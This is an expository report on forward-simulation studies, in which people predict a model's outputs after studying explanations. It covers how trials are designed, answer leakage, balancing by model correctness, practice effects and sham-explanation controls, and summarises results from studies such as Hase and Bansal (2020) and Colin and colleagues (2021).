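# Testing model explanations by asking people to predict the model: forward simulation, its incentives and its confounds

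## What a forward-simulation test asks people to do

Forward simulation is a way of testing explanations of AI models. Participants study some of a model's outputs along with explanations of them, then predict the model's outputs for new inputs. If they predict better than people who studied the same outputs without explanations, they learned something about the model from the explanations. The method belongs to explainable AI, a field that has produced many techniques for showing why a model gave a particular output, but far fewer studies of whether people learn anything from them.

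### One trial from start to finish

A lender might use a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a few classes, to label loan applications "good loan" or "bad loan". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) built one from records of the lending website Lending Club, where a bad loan meant late payment or default. Their classifier combined 400 decision trees, too many for anyone to keep in mind, so they used an algorithm to find short rules that describe parts of its behaviour. Under one rule, the model outputs "bad loan" if the applicant's FICO score (a standard American credit score) is 649 or lower. Under another, it outputs "good loan" if the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000. These rules come from the paper, but its tests with people used other data, and the applicants below are fictional.

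A participant begins with two learning examples. Ana has a score of 630 and wants $8,000. The model's output is "bad loan", and the explanation is the first rule. Ben has a score of 680 and also wants $8,000. The output is "good loan", and the explanation is the second rule. In the test item that follows, Carla has a score of 655 and wants $6,000. The participant sees no output or explanation and has to predict the model's output. The participant remembers that the cut-off was 649, sees that Carla's figures fall under the second rule, and answers "good loan". The researcher compares this answer with the model's actual output for Carla. Simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that match.

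A second participant, who sees Ana and Ben without the rules, knows only that 630 failed and 680 passed. Carla's score is exactly halfway between them, so this participant has to guess. This is the baseline condition, which has the same task and examples but no explanations. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions estimates how much the explanations contributed.

Not every applicant would reveal a difference. Anyone who has seen Ana's case would think Dev, with a score of 560, is a bad loan, with or without the rules. Ella, with a score of 690 and a request for $15,000, falls outside both rules, so everyone would have to guess. A study that used only applicants like Dev and Ella would find no benefit from explanations, however good they were.

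### The 2017 definition and three neighbouring tasks

Many studies start from the definition of forward simulation by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. People see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". Doshi-Velez and Kim placed forward simulation among the experiments that use real people but simplified tasks, which researchers can run with lay participants when the experts a system is meant for are hard to recruit.

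Three other tasks look similar on screen and measure something else.

| Task | What the participant sees | Question | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A new applicant, after studying explained examples | What will the model output? | The model's output |
| Counterfactual simulation | An applicant with the model's output and an explanation, then the same applicant with a detail changed | What will the model output now? | The model's output for the changed applicant |
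| Rating | An applicant, the model's output and an explanation | How good is this explanation? | Nothing; it is an opinion |
| Decision with AI help | An applicant, the AI's recommendation and perhaps an explanation | Should the lender accept? | The true outcome on record |

The meaning of "counterfactual simulation" has changed since 2017, when Doshi-Velez and Kim had participants say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output, such as a score above 649 in Ana's case. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal made the change themselves and had participants predict the result, because this scales better than collecting creative answers. This report uses their version. Participants see the model's output for the original input, which forward simulation withholds, so a lazy participant can simply repeat it. Hase and Bansal therefore chose their changes so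 that the output stayed the same only half the time.

With language models, the changed input is often a new question. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model's explanation is that humans live about 80 years on average, so a monkey would not outlive one. Annotators considered how the same model would answer whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some thought they could infer the answer from the explanation, because the model would compare lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation mentions neither animal. The researchers reduced this disagreement by asking the narrower question of whether the explanation logically entails an answer.

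Ratings are easier to collect than predictions, but they are a poor substitute for them. Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions.

Forward simulation is most easily confused with deciding a case with an AI's help. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications, most of them with the AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers scored each decision against the true outcome and separately counted agreement with the AI as reliance. The AI was wrong on three of the eight applications, so a participant who always followed it would have 100% reliance and 62.5% accuracy. A forward-simulation test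 would be pointless with the AI's prediction on the screen, because participants would already see the output they were asked to predict.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares two tasks that use the same 24 photographs of meals. One group was asked "What will the AI decide?" and predicted whether it would say that fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Another group made that judgment themselves, and in most conditions they could see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the first task forces people to attend to the AI and its explanations, while someone making a real decision can ignore both.

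### The explanations that recur

Many of the explanations under test are feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input, or feature, mattered to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one such method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. If a model labels a patient as having flu, for example, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

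SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), assigns each feature a share of the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output. Cau and Spano drew these shares as bars, one for each detail of a loan application. A bar was green if the detail counted toward acceptance and purple if it counted toward rejection, and longer bars showed larger contributions.

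An Anchor is a rule like the two in the loan example. It gives conditions under which the model nearly always produces the same output (the threshold is usually 95%), so participants can see where it applies. The 2018 paper shows two sentences in which LIME gives the word "not" opposite weights, because "not bad" is praise and "not good" is criticism. A reader who applies the weight from one sentence to the other will predict wrongly, and can't tell from the weights that it doesn't carry over.

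A saliency map is a feature attribution for images. The technique in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) highlights the areas of a picture that distinguish a given class. In a photograph of a husky, for example, the map might highlight the snow and not the dog, because the classifier has learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested people on such a classifier in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They note that a saliency map shows people where to look but not what to look for. A highlighted ear could matter because it is pointed or because it is narrow.

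A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it answered as it did, such as the remark about monkeys and lifespans. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes accounts the model writes after its answer from step-by-step reasoning it writes before. Either kind may read well and still be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes what drove the output.

### Why prediction is the test

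Forward simulation assumes that people who have grasped a rule can apply it to new cases. If an explanation conveys the model's rule, its readers should therefore be able to predict what the model will do next. Colin and colleagues add that the test catches two opposite failures. A printout of all a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could use it. A neat simplification would be easy to use but might misdescribe the model. People would predict badly from either one, even though the printout would get a high computed faithfulness score and the simplification might well get good ratings in a satisfaction survey.

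Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, make the more modest claim that prediction is a minimal requirement. They argue that if explanations don't help people predict the model in a controlled setting, where participants have nothing else to rely on, they are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That seems the safer reading, since they treat prediction as only one of several abilities that make up understanding.

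Participants have to predict the model's output, including its mistakes. For one meal in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the simulated AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Participants knew the true fat content because the researchers had printed it under the photograph, but the correct answer was still what an AI would decide if it saw avocados and bacon.

People can score well by giving the correct answer instead of trying to predict the model's output. The income classifier that Hase and Bansal used was right about 83% of the time. Someone who always knew whether a person earned more than $50,000, but knew nothing about the classifier, would match its output on about 83 of 100 randomly chosen cases. Hase and Bansal's test included as many wrong outputs as right ones, so the same person would match 50 of 100.

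### When the explanation contains the answer

Under the 2017 wording, participants would have received Carla's case with an explanation of the model's output for her. If that explanation were an Anchor, it would end with the words "good loan". This is answer leakage, where an explanation reveals the output without teaching people how the model works. Hase and Bansal make the same complaint about LIME, which displays a predicted probability.

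A SHAP explanation lets people calculate the model's output, because the average output and the features' contributions add up to it by construction. Suppose the average probability of "good loan" is 0.60, and the chart for one applicant shows −0.25 for the credit score, −0.10 for the amount and +0.05 for income. The sum is 0.30, so the model gives "bad loan" the higher probability. A person can work this out without knowing anything else about the model. Colin and colleagues describe an extreme case, an imaginary method whose explanations encode only the output and would therefore earn a perfect score without teaching anyone anything.

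The wording also makes it awkward to include a comparison group. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports a study that followed this wording, giving participants the input values and the explanation and asking for the output. Because the task was to work from the explanations, only the group that had them answered these questions, so there was no baseline for their accuracy.

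Some explanations, however, can stay visible during prediction without leaking the answer. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, one marked by a peak and the other by a valley. A heatmap over each curve, visible throughout the test, showed where the decisive stretch lay but not whether it was a peak or a valley. The stretch's position had nothing to do with the class, so participants had to identify the shape themselves and recall from training which class it marked. Even with fully correct heatmaps, they averaged 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Designers can check for a leak by asking whether someone who has seen none of the learning examples could answer from the explanation alone. That person could do so with a full SHAP chart but would have to guess with these heatmaps. If the explanation does give away the answer, the designer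 can hide explanations during the test or explain different cases from the ones tested.

### The decisions a designer faces

Earlier choices limit later ones, so it helps to settle them in this order and before collecting any data.

1. Which model to explain, with which kind of explanation, and how much of the explanation to display. A SHAP chart with its total and one without are different treatments.
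2. Which cases serve as learning examples and which as test items, in what order the rounds come, whether explanations stay visible during prediction, and on how many test items the model is wrong.
3. What to compare the explanations with. The baseline condition is the usual choice. A sham explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model, checks whether people merely try harder when there is more to look at.
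4. Who takes part, and how to measure their prior familiarity with lending, with machine learning and with the explanation method.
5. How to pay them: a flat payment, or an accuracy bonus that rises with each participant's own correct predictions.
6. Whether to add a tournament prize for ranking above other participants, which rewards something different from being right as often as possible.
7. How to score the answers and test the difference. Ribeiro and colleagues let participants in the Anchors study answer "I don't know"; Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every item.
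8. If the model writes free text, when two answers count as the same, and whether a stand-in predictor may do the task in place of people. Hong and Roth used a language model for this.
9. Which claim about the explanations the result could support, and which result would count against it.

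## Arranging the rounds and choosing the test items

After choosing the model and the kind of explanation, the designer decides what participants see and in what order. The usual starting point is Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment, which combined a fixed sequence of rounds with four rules for choosing items. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, follows the same plan in its two-phase forward test.

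### The four phases

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, each participant goes through these steps:

1. Study 16 learning examples. Each shows an input, its true label and the model's output, without an explanation.
2. Put the examples away and predict the model's output for new inputs, either 16 or 32 of them depending on the time available.
3. Return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations, and read them at any pace.
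4. Predict the model's output for the same test items again.

A participant who matches the model on 20 of 32 items in step 2 and on 23 in step 4 improves from 62.5% to 71.9%, a gain of 9.4 points. The person and the items are the same in both rounds, so neither unusual ability nor easy items can explain the gain. Colin and colleagues objected that practice could, because the round without explanations always comes first.

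The test needs no special software. Participants read the material and typed their answers in spreadsheets, while an experimenter guided them from file to file.

### The four rules

No earlier study had followed all four of Hase and Bansal's rules:

1. Test people on different inputs from the ones whose explanations they studied. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for both, so participants could read the output off the explanation.
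2. Compare the explanations with the same examples unexplained. People learn a lot from examples alone. When Colin and colleagues showed people five leaves with a classifier's outputs and no explanations, they went on to match the classifier on 70% of new leaves.
3. Balance the test items by model correctness, so that knowing the true label doesn't help.
4. Require an answer to every item.

Requiring an answer to every item matters most when explanations apply to few cases. Suppose that the Anchors a participant has studied cover 6 of 30 test items. If "I don't know" is allowed, the participant answers only those six, all correctly, and scores 100%. If every item needs an answer, the participant also guesses on the other 24, gets about 12 right, and scores about 18 out of 30, or 60%. Another participant, whose explanations give a rough idea of every case, might get 21 right, or 70%. That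 participant can predict more of the model's behaviour, but would rank below the first if people could skip items. Forced guesses add noise, but a designer can ask for a confidence rating with each answer to help identify them.

### What the 2020 study found

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They used two models, the income classifier and one that labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They tested five explanation methods on each model: LIME, Anchor, Prototype, Decision Boundary and Composite. Prototype shows the most similar case among those the model uses for comparison. Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the output flips. Composite combines the other four methods.

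Two students failed a screening test, and the researchers dropped the data of another who finished far too quickly. Ten students took a second test with a new dataset and method. The final data contained 2,166 responses from 39 tests, of which 1,103 were forward predictions and 1,063 were counterfactual ones.

The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

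| Method | Tabular data, both kinds of test | Text data, both kinds of test | Forward tests, both kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +5.70 ± 9.05 |
| Anchor | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +0.86 ± 10.48 |
| Prototype | +1.68 ± 10.07 | +3.68 ± 9.67 | −2.64 ± 9.59 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −1.93 ± 13.25 | −0.92 ± 11.87 |
| Composite | +0.33 ± 10.30 | +3.80 ± 11.09 | −2.07 ± 8.51 |

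LIME's gain on tabular data (p = .014) is the only significant one here, but it pools forward and counterfactual tests, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forward-simulation result. No method produced a significant gain on the forward tests alone, where LIME's gain was 5.70 points (p = .197). Hase and Bansal split their results by data type and by test type, but not by both at once, so LIME's effect on forward tests with tabular data remains unknown.

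Most of the intervals also extend about ten points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of five points. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason. Their results rule out very large benefits from most of these methods, but they don't show that the methods are useless.

### Balancing by model correctness

The film-review model was right on about 81% of reviews, so a participant who always gave the true label would score about 81% on randomly chosen reviews but only 50% on a balanced set. Balancing removes the reward for giving the true label, but people may still do it. If everyone did, both groups would score 50% and even an excellent explanation would seem to have no effect. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by checking in the screening test that students understood the balancing. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *ConSim*,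 which used language models in place of people. The classifier was wrong on half of the items, yet explanations made no detectable difference when the classes had their real names. They suspected that the language models were not using the explanations and were classifying the items themselves. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

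Showing the true labels in the learning examples may make it harder for participants to set the truth aside and predict the model's output. Colin and colleagues left the labels out, arguing that they serve no purpose in a test about the model's output and can bias participants. Including them lets people see where the model goes wrong, but a study should probably leave them out unless it is specifically about spotting errors.

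The main cost of balancing is an unrepresentative test. The film-review model's errors make up 19% of reviews in general and 50% of a balanced set, so each error counts for about 2.6 times its natural share. This can reverse a result. Suppose two groups score as follows:

| | Items the model gets right | Items the model gets wrong | Balanced test | Natural mix (81% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 90% | 20% | 55% | 76.7% |
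| With explanations | 80% | 40% | 60% | 72.4% |

In this made-up case, explanations raise accuracy by 5 points on the balanced test and lower it by 4.3 points on the mix of cases that people would meet in practice. Both figures are correct, because the explanations made people better at predicting the model's errors and worse at predicting its correct outputs. A study should report accuracy separately for these two kinds of case so that readers can weight them to suit their purpose.

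### When the model hardly ever errs

A balanced test of 32 items needs 16 that the model gets wrong, but a model that is right on 98% of 500 held-out cases makes only ten errors. One solution is to draw the items from a part of the task where the model does badly. Colin and colleagues tested explanations of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, using two classes that it often confused, the kit fox and the red fox. This gave them enough errors for a balanced test. None of the six kinds of heatmap they tried improved people's predictions.

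The drawback of this solution is that classes a good model confuses tend to look alike, and Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked similar. By selecting for errors, they may have chosen the pair on which heatmaps were least likely to help. The result is informative about foxes, but extending it to the rest of ImageNet would be risky.

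Another option is a task whose correct answers participants don't know. For their leaf experiment, Colin and colleagues chose two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, recruited participants who were unlikely to know botany, and skipped the balancing. This addresses what participants know at the start, but they can still learn to recognise the leaves during the study. If the classifier is nearly always right, learning to do so also lets them predict it. The group without explanations reached 79% by the last round, perhaps in this way. The gains from explanations could therefore reflect better knowledge of leaves as well as better knowledge of the model.

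*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a task that remains hard for people, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get about 60% right, while the models got 88% and 90%. Someone who gave their best guess about each review, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the model's, would match the better model on about 58% of reviews (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10). The group without explanations matched it on 57%, so there is no sign that they had learned anything about the model. The groups with explanations scored between 56% and 61%, and none of the differences was significant.

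Invented data goes further in preventing participants from relying on prior knowledge. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with peaks and valleys, the simulated AI never made a mistake, but no participant could have known beforehand which shape belonged to which class. However, the result concerns a very simple rule rather than a real model.

### Guessing from class counts

Even when the model is wrong on half the items, people can score well by always giving the same answer. If the model makes eight errors on 16 reviews but outputs "positive" for 12 of them, anyone who always answers "positive" scores 75%. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. With four of each, the model outputs "positive" for eight reviews and is wrong on eight, so always answering "positive", always answering "negative" and always giving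 the true label each score 50%. For tasks with more classes, Poché and colleagues chose samples that covered every class evenly.

Before recruiting anyone, it is worth running a few strategies that ignore the explanations on the chosen items, such as always giving the most common output or copying the output of the most similar learning example. If one of these strategies scores 70%, the test has little room to show a benefit from the explanations.

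When participants get feedback, balancing the classes exactly lets them beat chance by counting. The training phase of the experiment by Baer and colleagues had 20 trials, ten from each class, and participants saw the correct answer after each. Someone who knew about the even split could always guess the class with more trials left, which would average 12.3 correct answers out of 20, or 62%, without looking at the curves. This strategy doesn't work without feedback, and Baer and colleagues took their main measurement in a test phase that gave none. A designer who wants feedback during the test can draw each item's class at random, though the class counts may then be slightly uneven.

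### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Hiding explanations during the test is the simplest protection against answer leakage, and Hase and Bansal, Colin and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Poché and colleagues all did it. Studies that leave explanations visible need another safeguard, because people do read the answer off them. *CoAX* (2026) reports that some participants in a preliminary study with feature attributions chose the label that seemed to have more of its colour on the chart. This works on any chart that shows the direction of each feature's influence, as SHAP's does. When a chart shows only how much each feature mattered, participants have to work out the direction from cases they remember. Attributions without direction are therefore a reasonable compromise when explanations stay visible during the test. The heatmaps in the study by Baer and colleagues also left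 out direction.

Written explanations are harder to clean up, because people naturally mention the answer when they justify it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) used a language model to estimate how often human-written explanations give the label away, and arrived at about 85% for one collection (CoS-E) and 97% for another (e-SNLI). The paper doesn't treat this as a fault in the explanations. It corrects the measurement instead, in three steps:

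1. Check whether a predictor that sees only the explanation, without the input, can name the output. If so, the item counts as leaking.
2. Within the leaking items, and separately within the rest, calculate how much the explanation improves accuracy over the input alone.
3. Take the plain average of the two improvements, however many items each group contains.

Suppose explanations improve accuracy by 40 points on 97 leaking items but not at all on the other 3. The unadjusted gain is 38.8 points. The adjusted gain is 20, but half of its weight comes from only three items. One more correct answer among them would raise their average by 33 points and the adjusted gain by about 17. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that the adjustment can fail when most explanations leak, which by the estimates above is normal for human-written ones.

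A recent pilot study shows a difficulty with keeping explanations on the screen. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested explanations of bird classifiers on 33 people. In one task, participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each showing the model's evidence for a different, unnamed species. They picked the explanation they thought belonged to the bird's true species, and the researchers counted the pick as a successful simulation if it matched the model's prediction. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

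Removing the names keeps participants from reading the predicted species directly. They can still pick the explanation in which the evidence looks strongest, and the instructions hinted at this by warning that the true species "isn't always the one the model favours". Two of the four methods also placed another bird's picture beside the photograph, so participants could look for the closest likeness. Participants first read a description of each model with one sample explanation but did not study a set of learning examples, so their success had to come from the explanations in front of them or from what they could see of the bird.

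With the researchers' own method, participants picked the model's species on 51 of 99 trials. Working back from the published percentages, the model was wrong on 50 of the 99. On those 50, participants chose the model's wrong species 23 times and the true species 15 times, although they were asked for the true species. The explanations evidently steered people toward the model's choice. That might be useful to someone who always has the explanation at hand, but it doesn't show that people could predict the model's output for the next photograph. The study also had no group without explanations, and could hardly have had one in this format, because the explanations were the answer options. A forward test on the same birds would need to show participants a set of learning examples, then ask them to predict the model's output for new photographs.

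Leakage can also happen during learning, and hiding explanations at the test does not prevent it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines the version of *ConSim* with disguised class names, using "explanations" that contain only the classes themselves. These can raise scores on the test, because once a predictor has inferred that Class_0 means surgeon, it can answer from the biography, as it would have without the disguise. Disguised names are therefore a poor substitute for balancing if the explanations might reveal what the names stand for.

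### Memory load and reference sheets

Hase and Bansal didn't let students look back at the learning examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. They had a lot to remember. Each LIME explanation listed five features with their weights, so 16 explanations contained 80 weights, and students then made up to 32 predictions. Failure on such a test could mean that students learned nothing from the explanations or that they forgot what they had learned.

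One of the 2020 results may reflect forgetting. The Prototype method raised accuracy by 9.53 points (p = .032) on counterfactual tests, where the explanation stayed beside the input, but not on forward tests, where the explanation had been removed. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people see them next to the input. The evidence for forgetting is weak because people also answer different questions in the two tests.

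Later studies have reduced how much participants need to remember. Colin and colleagues split the session into three rounds, each with five learning examples and seven test items, and let participants consult the learning examples during the test. *CRAFT* (2022), which tested a newer kind of explanation for image models, used the same arrangement. Arora and colleagues hid explanations during the test but inserted a test item after every two training examples, so participants never had to remember much for long.

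Neither remedy guarantees a positive result. Explanations still made no difference to predictions about hotel reviews or foxes, so forgetting can't fully explain the many disappointing findings. But a reference sheet rules out forgetting as the reason for a null result, and it is probably closer to practice, where few people would have to predict a model from memory. Both groups need a sheet, and the baseline group's should show the same examples without the explanations. Otherwise the comparison will mix the effect of the explanations with the effect of having notes. Sheets also make it easier to copy the answer from a similar example, which is another reason to check how accurate copying would be.

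### How many examples, and which ones

Most of these studies use between 15 and 20 learning examples. More examples also help the group without explanations, so the measured benefit of explanations depends on when people are tested. The rounds in the experiments by Colin and colleagues show this. The table gives simulation accuracy for the leaf task and for the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. Grad-CAM is another technique for making heatmaps.

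| Examples seen | Leaves, no explanations | Leaves, saliency maps | Huskies, no explanations | Huskies, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.1% | 83.2% | 55.7% | 77.6% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 88.7% | 66.2% | 85.7% |
| 15 | 78.6% | 82.4% | 62.9% | 84.1% |

For leaves, the advantage of explanations shrinks from 13 points to 4. Researchers who tested only once, after 15 examples, might have concluded that saliency maps hardly help. For huskies, the advantage stays at about 20 points throughout, presumably because few people would think to look at the snow without a hint. Each cell is based on roughly 30 people and seven items, so part of the drop for leaves may be noise. Even so, testing after each block takes little extra effort and shows whether explanations teach people something they would otherwise miss or only help them learn faster.

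Extra examples may add little beyond some point. In the study by Baer and colleagues, the group with fully correct heatmaps was reliably above chance by the seventh training trial, while the groups with less accurate heatmaps were still near chance after 20 trials.

The choice of examples can favour one method over another. Hase and Bansal used the same 16 for every method, and note that they could have equalised reading time instead. LIME and Anchor have procedures for selecting a small set of examples that covers as many kinds of input as possible, but Hase and Bansal didn't use them because the other methods had no equivalent. This may have put Anchor at a disadvantage, since its rules are useful only if the participant has seen one that fits the case at hand.

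Experimenters can give all participants the same test items or use several sets. Hase and Bansal used the same items for all participants with a given dataset, so no method could benefit from easier ones, but the result may depend on the peculiarities of 16 or 32 inputs. Arora and colleagues kept the training examples fixed but divided participants into five cohorts with different test items, and used the same five cohorts for every explanation method. This keeps the comparison between methods fair and bases the result on five times as many reviews.

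## Control conditions and what each one rules out

When people predict a model better after reading its explanations, they may have learned how the model works from those explanations. They may also have improved with practice, paid closer attention because there was more to look at, or had more information or time than the comparison group. A baseline condition doesn't rule out all of these other causes, so most need their own control.

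### Practice and a second look at the items

The participant from the previous section matched the model on 20 of 32 items before reading explanations and on 23 afterwards. Some of that gain may come from repetition, because the participant also reviewed the same 16 examples and thought about the same 32 items a second time. To measure this effect, a repetition group goes through the same four phases but sees the examples again without explanations. If the group's average rises from 20 to 22, repetition accounts for two of the three extra matches, and the explanations added 3.1 percentage points rather than 9.4.

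Hase and Bansal had no such group, and Colin and colleagues warned that learning effects can "heavily bias" results like theirs. Practice alone could improve scores in the second test, because nothing in the four-phase design excludes it. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), which copied that design, is therefore wrong to say that any improvement can come only from the explanations.

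The size of the practice effect in these studies is less clear. Practice should raise scores, yet several before-and-after studies have found almost no rise. The five score changes in Hase and Bansal's forward tests average 0.2 points. In the anomaly study, about 240 people predicted whether a model would accept a review as being about chocolate bars, and scores changed by −3.4, −0.5 and +0.4 points for the three explanation methods. Either practice had little effect or the explanations did enough harm to cancel it. Practice is therefore a much stronger objection to a before-and-after study that reports a gain than to one that reports none. Tiredness could still hide a real benefit, and a repetition group would reveal that too.

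The design is still used. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, ran the four phases with 36 students, who predicted whether a detector would label a text as human or machine writing. They concede that their measure combines the effect of the explanations with the effect of growing familiarity with such texts, but argue that it can still compare the methods fairly. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points with SHAP and 0.5 with Anchor, and fell by 9.7 with LIME (p = .006). Their table gives the LIME result as −13.12% because they divide the fall by the starting score.

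If practice added 3 points to everyone's score, the effects of the explanations would be −0.7, −2.5 and −12.7. The methods would rank in the same order, because the same 3 points are subtracted from each, but none of them would have helped.

This defence assumes that practice helps equally under every method, which may not be true. SHAP scored every word of a text and LIME only ten, so the SHAP group may have spent longer with the examples. The groups also started from different levels, 69.4% for Anchor and 75.5% for SHAP. The significance tests compare each method's two rounds, so they don't test the ranking of the methods. A before-and-after study can help someone choose between methods, but it needs a repetition group to show that any of them is better than no explanation.

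### Engagement and sham explanations

A sham explanation is the control for extra effort. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) distinguishes two ways to use one. Researchers can compare it with the baseline to see whether the mere presence of an explanation changes anything, or with the real explanation to see whether the content matters.

Much of the case for using sham explanations as a control comes from research on satisfaction and trust. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction, so a control group without explanations is too easy to beat. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence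 (XAI)* (2024), even a meaningless numeric "explanation" has led both AI experts and novices to trust a system too much. Whether sham explanations also raise simulation accuracy is a separate question, which the experiments by Colin and colleagues address directly.

### Three image tasks with a baseline and a sham

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. After screening, they analysed data from 242 people on huskies and wolves, 240 on leaves, and 241 on the two kinds of fox from ImageNet. Each person took part in one of eight conditions, with about 30 people in each. Six conditions showed heatmaps, each made by a different feature-attribution method. One method, Occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. The other five calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes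 in the image or in the network's internal features.

The other two conditions were a baseline and a sham. The sham was a map of the areas that naturally draw the eye. It looks much like the other heatmaps, but a program computes it from the photograph alone, without using the classifier.

The researchers summarise the results in a ratio:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output for a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ is a person who has studied K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾ is a person who has studied the same K examples without them. In other words, Utility-K is simulation accuracy with explanations divided by baseline accuracy. A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. For huskies and wolves, the figures are:

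| Examples seen | Baseline | Sham | Grad-CAM | Utility-K, sham | Utility-K, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.7% | 53.3% | 77.6% | 0.96 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 66.2% | 61.0% | 85.7% | 0.92 | 1.29 |
| 15 | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| Average | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 0.95 | 1.34 |

The paper defines the overall Utility score as the area under the curve of these values, but a plain average reproduces the published 1.34. The next table gives the overall score for each condition. An asterisk marks a method significantly better than the baseline.

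| Condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

SmoothGrad was the only method to beat the baseline significantly on both huskies and leaves, and none did so on the foxes.

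Utility scores aren't comparable between tasks, because the highest possible score depends on the baseline. Someone who predicted every leaf correctly would score only 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM's score on huskies, where accuracy was 82.5%. The raw accuracies should always appear beside the ratio.

### Is a wrong explanation worse than none?

Colin and colleagues write that the sham lowered people's ability to predict the classifier, "suggesting that giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving no explanations at all". The sham scores of 0.95 and 0.94 are consistent with this, but the 1.02 for leaves is not. The paper reports no test of the sham against the baseline, but its figures allow a rough one, since about 30 people each predicted 21 test items, giving about 630 predictions per condition.

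| Task | Baseline | Sham | Difference in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | −3.0 | −8.4 to +2.4 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | +1.6 | −3.2 to +6.3 |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | −3.8 | −9.2 to +1.6 |

All three intervals include zero, and they are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats one person's answers as independent of each other. For the foxes, the researchers also found no significant difference in their own test across all eight conditions. These data don't establish the statement, though it may be true.

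It also treats "non-informative" and "wrong" as the same. On a photograph of a husky, a map of what catches the eye probably marks the dog, but this classifier relies on the background, so the map would mislead people. On a task where the classifier does use the most striking part of the picture, the same map would be a fairly good explanation. Designers should check how much their sham explanations overlap with the real ones before calling them uninformative.

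The sham shows that engagement can't explain the main results. On huskies, Grad-CAM beat it by 23.9 points. On leaves, saliency maps beat it by 8.0 points, with an interval of roughly 3.7 to 12.4 by the same method. A study with a sham but no baseline would be harder to interpret, because a misleading sham makes any real explanation look better. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends a baseline without explanations and, for studies that compare methods, another with random explanations. If there is money for only one control, it should be the baseline without explanations.

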